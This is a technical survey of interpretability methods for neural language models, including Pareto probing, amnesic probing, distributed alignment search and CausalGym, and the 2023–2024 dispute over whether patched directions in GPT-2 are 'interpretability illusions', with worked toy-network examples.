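In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) objected that description length depends on a choice made in advance. In a code that sends the weights, a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible probes, determines how many bits each probe takes. A researcher can pick a prior that gives a favoured probe a short code. The online code avoids an explicit prior, but it still depends on the type of probe and training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on.

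They proposed reporting accuracy and complexity separately. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose complexity is scaled from 0 to 1, and one probe has complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.5, a second has 0.6 and 0.9, and a third has 0.7 and 0.8. The third is not Pareto optimal because the second is simpler and more accurate. The other two form the frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56. A hidden state has a high Pareto hypervolume if simple probes are already accurate on it and complex probes are even more accurate.

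They showed that pursuing either goal alone leads to absurd results. Pursuing only accuracy is open to the data-processing argument, while pursuing only simplicity favours a one-hot encoding, which gives every word its own coordinate and contains no grammar. This encoding does best because very simple probes can't use much besides word identity, which is enough for most of the task. A dictionary that stored each word's most common tag scored 86% on English parts of speech.

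Even when both goals were considered, BERT looked poor on part-of-speech tagging. When Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the overall size of a linear probe's weights, fastText and one-hot vectors between them beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They attributed this to the task being too easy and turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to recover the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. For this task, they measured complexity by how well each probe could memorize shuffled training labels. BERT's hypervolume for parsing in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where fastText had 0.27 and BERT 0.25.

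The choice of complexity measure still affects the result. For Marathi parts of speech, BERT scores 0.80 and fastText 0.78 when complexity is measured by the size of the probe's weights, but BERT scores 0.50 and fastText 0.57 when it is measured by the probe's ability to memorize. Pimentel and colleagues called the measurement of complexity "a very open problem". Pareto probing improves on a single score by showing the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but researchers must still choose how to measure complexity.

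### From decodable to used

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to doubt that a better-designed probe could show what information a network uses. Ritchie and colleagues had raised the same doubt about decoding the brain.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. In one pair of networks, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal.

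The researchers gained more control with an artificial task, in which the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet probes of every size they tried, from one layer of 10 units to two layers of 1,000, could detect it from the hidden states at well above chance. Restricting the probe therefore doesn't solve this problem, because a network can encode irrelevant information in a form that even a small probe can extract.

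To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to intervene on it, as they do with brains. Belinkov describes an early attempt from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests that the probe had found information the model used.

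In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information instead. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words, and compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

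| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Commonest label (%) | Word prediction before (%) | Word prediction after (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

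Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information seriously damaged word prediction, far more than removing random directions did. The result for dependency labels is less informative, because the procedure removed 738 directions and almost any deletion on that scale ruins the hidden state. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample for such a test.

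BERT could see the word it had to predict in these runs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. So BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from context, and whether a network uses a piece of information depends on the task it is performing.

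Intervention added the evidence that probing lacked, but it didn't settle how expressive the map should be. Amnesic probing removes only what linear probes can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, again with the words visible, later layers largely recovered it, and probes there scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The information must have survived in a non-linear form, or in clues such as the words' identities. So if a deletion doesn't change behaviour, the network may not use the property, or it may use the property in a form that the linear probes missed.

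Elazar and colleagues hoped that non-linear removal methods would replace theirs. But a method that kept any decoder from recovering a word's part of speech would also have to erase much of the word's identity, since a simple dictionary that maps words to parts of speech is right 86% of the time in English. BERT would then fail to predict words whether or not it used parts of speech. Interchange interventions avoid deletion, but they too depend on a map. Later, researchers who searched for such maps borrowed control tasks to check their results.

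## Causal searches restricted to linear subspaces, 2021 to 2024

The first researchers to test algorithms with interchange interventions looked for each variable in a fixed group of neurons. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrated this with a network that adds three numbers. If a group of neurons holds the sum of the first two, an interchange intervention on that group with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) changes the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

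They applied the method to BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every" and "not". BERT reached 88% accuracy and partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network reached 46% and showed no such match.

Searching over groups of neurons has two drawbacks. The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of neurons, and there are already about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. Also, if the network stores a variable along a direction that combines several neurons, no group will isolate it.

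### Learning the rotation

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues addressed both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the rotation that raised IIA on hierarchical equality from 0.60 to 1.00. DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose a site in the network and the number of coordinates for each variable. Start from an arbitrary rotation.
2. Pick a base, a source and a variable, and run the interchange intervention in the algorithm to get the target output.
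3. Run the matching intervention in the network, with the current rotation as the alignment map: rotate both hidden states, swap the variable's coordinates, rotate back.
4. Compute the cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network now gives to the target output.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce this loss, and repeat with new inputs. The network's own weights never change.

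If a variable gets only one coordinate, the rotation reduces to a single direction. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods that look for such directions, use this formula for the swap:

h′ = h_base + (a · h_source − a · h_base) a

Here a is a vector of length 1, and a · h is the position of hidden state h along it. The formula replaces the base's position along a with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. In the earlier two-neuron example, the base state was (−0.34, 0.94), the source state was (0.60, 1.28), and the variable p lay along a = (0.94, 0.34). The base's position along a is 0 and the source's is 1, so the swap adds a to the base and gives (0.60, 1.28), the same result as the rotation.

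For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers and tried three algorithms that all solve the task. With 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable, DAS gave these IIAs, where 0.50 is chance:

| Inner variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 (both equalities) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| E1 only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of x1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

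These are the best of three runs, scored on the training data. The natural interpretation is that the network compares the objects in each pair by the first layer, then merges the two results into an answer, so the third layer no longer represents the two equalities separately. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear maps, IIA again fell sharply by the third layer.

The search is also imperfect. A rotation that works for E1 and E2 together should work for E1 alone, so if both rows come from the same trained network, a rotation scoring close to 1.00 existed for E1, but DAS found one scoring only 0.90. The search over neurons was weaker still, because it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. When Geiger and colleagues converted a learned rotation into the nearest assignment of individual neurons, IIA was 0.73, above the 0.60 that the search had found. The gap between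 neurons and directions is therefore real, but smaller than in the headline comparison.

### Price comparison in Alpaca

With DAS, the researcher has to guess how many coordinates a variable needs, which is impractical when a hidden state has thousands. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too. Each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.7, the intervention takes 70% of the coordinate's value from the source and 30% from the base. Training gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and the final test rounds them. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the hidden state.

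Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of the language model LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to answer "Yes" only if a price lay between two bounds. With bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, the right answer is "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

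| Inner variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

"Interpretability at Scale" concludes that Alpaca checks the price against each bound. The same kind of map did much worse on the last two of the four algorithms tested, which is good evidence that it can't fit every algorithm. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the intervention has to transfer only true-or-false values for the first two algorithms and amounts of money for the others. A search that was merely good at flipping answers would also favour the first two.

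The transfer tests are more convincing. Wu and colleagues trained a map for the lower-bound variable on prompts with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first set and 0.95 on the second. For the algorithm with two variables, IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, both when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A map that had only learned to push the network towards the word "Yes" should have failed the "True" and "False" test.

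Oddly, IIA can exceed the network's own accuracy, as 0.90 does here. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA still reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. A less favorable explanation is that the map performs part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw the same excess with linear maps on indirect object identification, and inferred that the map may also "learn the task".

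### Reasons for allowing only linear maps

Geiger and colleagues pointed out that DAS could use any invertible map that gradient descent can train, not only a rotation, and that a non-linear map might suit some variables better. They expected non-linear maps to be hard to find, and unlikely to be needed given the linear connections inside networks.

Linear maps have worked well on many tasks. In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues list studies that located variables linearly for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, board games, truthfulness and syntax, among others. But they add that all of this work assumes linear maps can identify the relevant structure if it is there. A search confined to linear subspaces can find only linear structure, so its successes are weak evidence of how much it misses. Wu and colleagues accept that their method might miss a variable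 that Alpaca stores in a highly non-linear way.

A better reason comes from the architecture. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token position has a hidden state called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Both take in the hidden state through weight matrices, so an MLP neuron starts from a weighted sum, which depends only on the state's position along one direction. DiCarlo and Cox made the same argument about the brain, but a weighted sum only approximates what a biological neuron does, whereas an artificial neuron computes it exactly.

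However, the neurons in a layer can together extract information that no single weighted sum captures. The hand-built network described earlier, for example, uses two neurons to detect whether x1 equals x2. Suppose a hidden state stores the difference x1 − x2 along one direction. The difference is 0 when the inputs match and 1 or −1 when they don't, so no single threshold separates the two cases and a linear probe would fail. Two such neurons can separate them, because one responds to 1 and the other to −1.

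DAS also succeeds, because swapping the difference also swaps whether it is zero. Linear alignment maps are therefore more permissive than linear probes. The variable must depend only on the state's position within some subspace, but it can depend on that position in any way. The architecture doesn't guarantee that each variable has its own subspace. Arora and colleagues argue that any feature of the input that affects the output must pass through the residual stream at every layer, so a two-valued feature should have a direction there. The information must be there, but inferring that it lies along a direction requires the linear representation hypothesis, which they assume.

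An intervention can transfer a variable that the network has not yet computed. In the hierarchical equality task, copying x1 and x2 from the source input into the base input gives the network the source's first pair and the base's second. Any network that solves the task will then output what the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 1 without any rotation, even though no layer has yet compared x1 with x2. Finding E1 in the first layer with a rotation therefore does not show that the network has computed it, even though the rotation could not have computed it either, since whether x1 equals x2 is not a linear function of the inputs.

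Geiger and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside the coordinates they had found for E1, to look for the identity of x1 alone. IIA was 0.51, so the first layer seems to store the equality and not the objects, at least as far as a linear search can detect. They also ran the check on a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, such as a sentence about a taxi and the same sentence about a car. DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. Inside its coordinates, the second rotation found the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.98. BERT was apparently storing the identities of both words at that point, so the perfect score did not show that it had already computed the relation between them.

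The last argument for linear maps is that they have few parameters and so are less likely to overfit, but the number of parameters grows with the number of neurons. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 free parameters, whereas the rotation matrix Wu and colleagues used for Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional hidden state had 16.8 million entries. A single direction needs only one number per neuron, but in the larger models Arora and colleagues studied, that is still more than their 400 training examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a supervised search may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and that this danger grows as the tools become more powerful. Transfer tests like those on Alpaca guard against this more directly than counting parameters does.

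### What DAS finds in random networks

A network with random weights has not learned an algorithm for the task, so a high IIA there suggests a problem with the search. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They had predicted this, because more neurons provide more accidental structure to search. Yet they concluded that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure", which fits the results for small networks much better than those for large ones.

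Wu and colleagues repeated the check with a randomly initialised copy of LLaMA. The network got almost nothing right on its own, but after DAS training, IIA ranged from 0 to 0.69 depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.66, so at the better sites DAS had mostly found a way to push the network towards "Yes" or "No" without distinguishing when each was right. It could also push the network towards the words "dog" and "give".

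These maps scored zero on every transfer test and on a second random network. Wu and colleagues concluded that the structure had arisen by chance and that such accidents might be more common in very large models. Chance is a poor explanation for Alpaca's maps, since those did transfer. The linear maps were also fairly limited compared with the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues later tried on random networks.

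### Control tasks for interventions

DAS is flexible enough to succeed even on random networks, where there is nothing to find. Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to test how much of its success on trained networks came from the same flexibility. Their benchmark, CausalGym, has 29 tasks, nearly all about English grammar. In one, the base input begins "The author near the senators" and the source input begins "The authors near the senators". A successful swap makes the model continue the base with "are" instead of "is".

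They measured the effect of a swap by its log odds-ratio. If a model gives "is" nine times the probability of "are" before the swap, and "are" nine times the probability of "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 81, so the swap scores the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.4. A swap that leaves the odds unchanged scores 0.

In the control version, the inputs stay the same but the two correct words become "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for instance, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". No trained model has a reason to continue the sentences this way. Selectivity is again the real score minus the control score. Arora and colleagues compared DAS with several other ways to choose a direction, including linear probes, on the Pythia family of language models. The scores below average over all tasks and layers, using the best token position in each layer:

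| Pythia model (parameters) | DAS: effect | Probe: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Before the correction, DAS had a far larger effect than probes at every model size. After it, DAS kept a small lead in the three smallest models, and probes were ahead in the other six. In the three largest, DAS also fell behind an even simpler method, which takes the difference between the two classes' average hidden states. Most of DAS's advantage therefore came from its training on the model's outputs, which taught it to produce whichever words the researchers asked for. DAS also found effects in an untrained version of the 1-billion-parameter model.

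Arora and colleagues tested on new examples, but such a test would not catch this problem. Hewitt and Liang's control gave each word its own arbitrary tag, so a probe had to memorize the tags one by one. The control in CausalGym keeps the real division of the inputs into two classes and makes only the outputs arbitrary, so a direction that links singular subjects to "dog" works just as well for a new singular subject. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, and having few parameters offers little protection, since these maps were single directions.

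The control somewhat favors probes when used to rank methods. A probe never sees the model's outputs during training, so it cannot learn "dog" and "give" and passes almost automatically. Its selectivity can even exceed its effect, because an unrelated direction will sometimes push the arbitrary words the wrong way. Low selectivity also doesn't prove that a direction found on the real task is spurious, since a search that can force arbitrary outputs may still find the direction the network uses when there is one. In the two tasks that Arora and colleagues studied in detail, DAS and probes largely agreed on which token positions mattered at each layer, which suggests that DAS was detecting something real. But the size of DAS's effect could not show how much of it came from the network's usual mechanism.

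## Patches that switch on an unused pathway: the dispute of 2023 and 2024

The control tasks in CausalGym showed that DAS can make a network produce words it has no reason to produce, but they didn't explain how a single direction could do this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found one explanation, which is that a patch can act through a pathway the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs and still change the output exactly as if it had replaced the right variable. They called this an interpretability illusion, but the researchers who developed DAS replied that it wasn't one.

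### A network with three neurons

The simplest example is a network that copies its input. It takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and applies the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron also equals x, but its output weight is 0, so changing it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second neuron is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it were set to another value.

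Suppose the algorithm has one inner variable, which stores x. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Taken from the source | Patched hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
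| Direction midway between the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base's position along it is 0.71 and the source's is 3.54, so the patch adds 2.83 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The new output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. For any base x and source x′, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′, so IIA is 1, as it is for the third neuron.

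The patch leaves the third neuron at the base's value. The two inputs differ along the first neuron, which can't affect the output, but the patch turns that difference into a change in the second neuron, which can. Swapping both neurons separately has no effect, even though the plane they span contains v. Patching a small subspace can therefore change the output even when patching a larger subspace that contains it does not.

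### The general formula

As in DAS, a patch along a direction v of length 1 adds (v · h_source − v · h_base) v to the base's hidden state. Let W be the next weight matrix, and let v = (d + m)/√2, where d is a disconnected direction and m is a dormant one at right angles to it. Since W sends d to zero, and both inputs have the same position along m, the next layer receives

Wh′ = Wh_base + ½ (d · h_source − d · h_base) Wm

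The term in brackets depends only on the disconnected direction d, and the vector it multiplies depends only on the dormant direction m. In the toy network the bracket is 4 and Wm is 2, so the output rises by ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. If v makes an angle α with d, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°, when v contains equal parts of d and m. Sutter, Yao and colleagues later used the name "parasite features" for learned features that join two unrelated directions in this way.

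The directions that W sends to zero form its null space, and the directions at right angles to all of these form its row space. Any direction is the sum of a part from each. The null space is especially large inside an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 activations, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix that returns it to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, therefore have no effect downstream.

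### One direction in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. Four attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, write a signal to the residual stream at the last token that mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. Wang and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups of heads, contributed little.

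Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name order in the inner activations of that MLP and in the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in name order, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". A successful patch gives the copying heads the wrong order, so they copy "John" instead of "Mary".

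To measure success, they used logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let D be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable. The measure is the fraction of this difference that the patch removes:

decrease = 1 − D_patched / D_original

A decrease of 0% means no change, and a decrease above 100% means the model gives the repeated name a higher probability than the right answer. A negative value means the patch strengthened the right answer.

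| What the patch swaps | Decrease in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole inner state | −8% | 0.000 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 0.042 |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.002 |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0.000 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 0.548 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 0.748 |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 0.631 |
| Its null-space part only | 13.9% | 0.004 |

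Patching the MLP's whole inner state slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. The row-space part of that direction removed only 13.5% by itself, so it was nearly dormant. The null-space part had no effect by itself, as the algebra requires. Most of the effect appeared only when one direction combined both parts. The two parts had lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture that works best in theory.

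Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, places and objects, in a sentence template that DAS had not seen in training.

### Telling the two directions apart

The residual-stream direction passed the same test, since removing its null-space part lowered the decrease only from 140.7% to 127.5%. But the test needed an extra assumption, because every direction in the residual stream can directly affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as null if it did not directly affect where the three main copying heads attend. This choice relied on Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis, which would not exist for a new task.

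They therefore looked for evidence without using DAS, by calculating the direction in the residual stream that would most shift the copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Patching along this direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference. Its cosine similarity to the direction DAS had learned was 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would score about 0.03. So DAS had found roughly the direction the copying heads read.

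They also checked which components write to the learned residual-stream direction. In layers 5 to 8, only the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values for the two name orders. On ordinary inputs, the MLP wrote almost nothing about the order, but after the patch along its own learned direction, it wrote a strong signal for the opposite order.

The contrast remained when they repeated the search with 100 directions instead of one. The MLP patch then reduced the logit difference by 62%. They also split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and swapped all 200 parts as separate coordinates, so that differences in the null space could no longer cause movement in the row space. This lowered the reduction to 17%. In the residual stream, the same split changed the reduction only from 190% to 200%.

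In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that a patch made in an MLP with random weights. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than before. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect can't depend on what the layer has learned to compute. It depends on the layer's position after the heads that write the name order and before those that read it.

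### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues argued that the same thing should happen in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Suppose an early component writes a two-valued feature along a direction r, and a later component reads it. An MLP in between needs two directions for the construction:

1. A direction that can steer the output. The MLP's output matrix can write any vector to the residual stream, because it has full rank, so some direction inside the MLP produces r.
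2. A direction that separates the inputs but has no effect. The MLP receives the feature along with everything else in the residual stream. If the feature is still linearly decodable in the null space after the non-linear step, such a direction exists.

Makelov and colleagues checked the rank for GPT-2 small, and the first condition then follows from linear algebra. The second needs an empirical test because the non-linear step could destroy the information. They took random directions in the residual stream and used linear regression to predict each state's position along them from the MLP's inner activations. The regression explained 71% of the variance on average. In another test, they added or subtracted a random vector with 1% of the hidden state's length, and a linear classifier distinguished the two cases correctly 87% of the time.

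Those two tests used all of the MLP's activations rather than only the null space. For the null space, Makelov and colleagues compared the geometry of hidden states before the non-linear step with their geometry after it and after projection onto the null space. The two geometries agreed closely in every layer except the first, and Makelov and colleagues proved that perfect agreement would preserve the linear separability of classes. Their argument is convincing for features that are linear in the residual stream, but they demonstrated the whole effect on only two tasks.

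### Editing facts

Their second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained one direction inside an MLP so that patching it would change the model's answer, such as from "Paris" to "Rome" for the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". These patches often succeeded, but patching the MLP's whole inner state or only the row-space part of the direction had almost no effect.

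This result bears on a puzzle about model editing. ROME, a method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by replacing an MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ. For any hidden state h inside the MLP, the edit adds (b · h)a to the output. Researchers call it a rank-one edit because it can add only multiples of the vector a. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

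A patch along v adds (v · h_source − v · h_base)Wv to the MLP's output. Editing the weights from W to W + abᵀ adds the same vector at that token if a is that vector and b · h_base = 1. Every successful patch along one direction therefore has a matching edit. The edit is permanent and acts on every token, while the patch acts on only one, but in practice they had nearly the same effect on the model's answers.

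Makelov and colleagues also approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. Once they removed the null-space part, the interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact. It can still be a good edit, since its purpose is to change the network rather than to explain it.

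### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed that such directions are common but denied that anything about them is illusory. In their view these are facts about how networks represent information, and a good method should find them.

Their first argument is that the null-space test can reject an explanation everyone would accept. In the toy network, the third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, patching along the whole direction gives 5. They calculated that patching along the row-space part gives only 1.8, so under the test the third neuron would count as an illusion, even though it obviously carries x.

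This calculation depends on the row-space part having length 0.45, whereas the patch formula assumes a direction of length 1. Because the direction appears twice in the formula, the effect shrinks by the square of the length, from 4 to 0.8. If the row-space part is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the parts, and write that this makes the illusory effect even larger. But rescaling removes the effect in the comparison between the two patches.

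The counterexample therefore fails, but the test still can't identify the supposedly illusory direction in the toy network used to introduce the problem. The network has only one output, so its row space is a single line, and every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part after rescaling. The supposedly illusory direction therefore also gives 5 and passes. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which makes it look more genuine than the third neuron. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the row space has 768 dimensions and a direction's row-space part can be nearly dormant.

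Wu and colleagues also argue, independently of the arithmetic, that nothing keeps the states that inputs produce from having a part in the null space of the next matrix, so a representation that the network really uses will normally have one. They are right, so a null-space part alone is no sign of a problem. The evidence against the MLP direction is that most of its effect disappears without that part.

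### Was there an effect to explain?

Another objection was to measuring a patch's effect by the decrease in logit difference. Wu and colleagues pointed out that a large decrease may mean very little. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model's behaviour hardly changes. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure, and contrasted it with IIAs of around 0.85 in their study of Alpaca.

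GPT-2 small rarely gives the two names such close probabilities on these sentences. At the average logit difference of 3.5, the right name is 33 times as probable as the other, and a 46.7% decrease in the difference lowers that to between six and seven times. Makelov and colleagues had also said they expected few answers to flip, because several heads contribute to the signal and changing one is seldom enough. Three changes that each removed half of the difference would reverse the answer.

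Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this explanation. They repeated the search and got similar results, with an IIA of about 0.70 in the residual stream after layer 8 and 0.04 in the MLP. They then ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately. IIA was 0 for every head, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the name order, although the attention layer's combined output reached about 0.48. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a low IIA that a component is irrelevant, because the same reasoning would rule out those two heads along with the irrelevant MLP.

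The MLP direction's IIA was too low for anyone relying on IIA to mistake it for a good match to the algorithm, and DAS did far better at the site the network actually uses. The GPT-2 experiment therefore shows that a patch can have a sizeable effect through a dormant pathway, but not that such a pathway in a language model can produce the high IIAs that researchers usually report as successes.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction matches only a trivial algorithm, which returns the source's answer, and that many directions would fit a single pair. They would train on many examples and test on others. The conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are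 Looking for?*, itself states that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. (Atticus Geiger, a developer of DAS, is an author of both that version and the reply.)

So the patches on factual recall are weak evidence against DAS as its developers use it. This does not affect the conclusion about editing, because ROME also edits one fact at a time, and the match between patches and edits follows algebraically.

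Wu and colleagues also objected to drawing causal conclusions from how well activations along a direction separate the two name orders, since activations can track a concept without affecting behaviour. The criticism would be fair if the separation were the only evidence, but Makelov and colleagues had also intervened on each part of the direction. Wu and colleagues do not address the experiment with random MLP weights, which seems to me the best evidence that the layer's own computation is irrelevant.

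### Rotating the toy network

The deepest disagreement is about what makes one direction the true carrier of x. The toy network can be described in new coordinates without changing anything it computes. Makelov and colleagues give a rotation whose first axis is the "illusory" direction:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hidden state | x | 0 | x |
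| Original output weights | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rotated hidden state | 0.71x | −1.22x | 0 |
| Rotated output weights | 1.41 | 0 | 1.73 |

In the rotated network, the direction that looked illusory is the first coordinate, which carries x to the output. The second coordinate is disconnected and the third is dormant. The original third neuron is now a mixture of these two, so it fits the definition of an illusion. Larger patches also behave as oddly as they did in the original network. Swapping the whole plane formed by the new second and third coordinates leaves the output at 1, although that plane contains the original third neuron.

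Both patches take the network outside its normal range of states, so that criterion can't decide between them either. Ordinary inputs always produce states of the form (x, 0, x). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and patching the other direction gives (3, 2, 1), neither of which has this form.

Wu and colleagues use a slightly different rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. The network then has two positive copies of x, and patching either one changes the output correctly. They conclude that the network has more than one correct causal abstraction, and that interchange interventions can't single out one of them as the real structure. They are right about the toy network, because if any rotation is allowed, nothing in its weights or behaviour gives a reason to prefer the third neuron.

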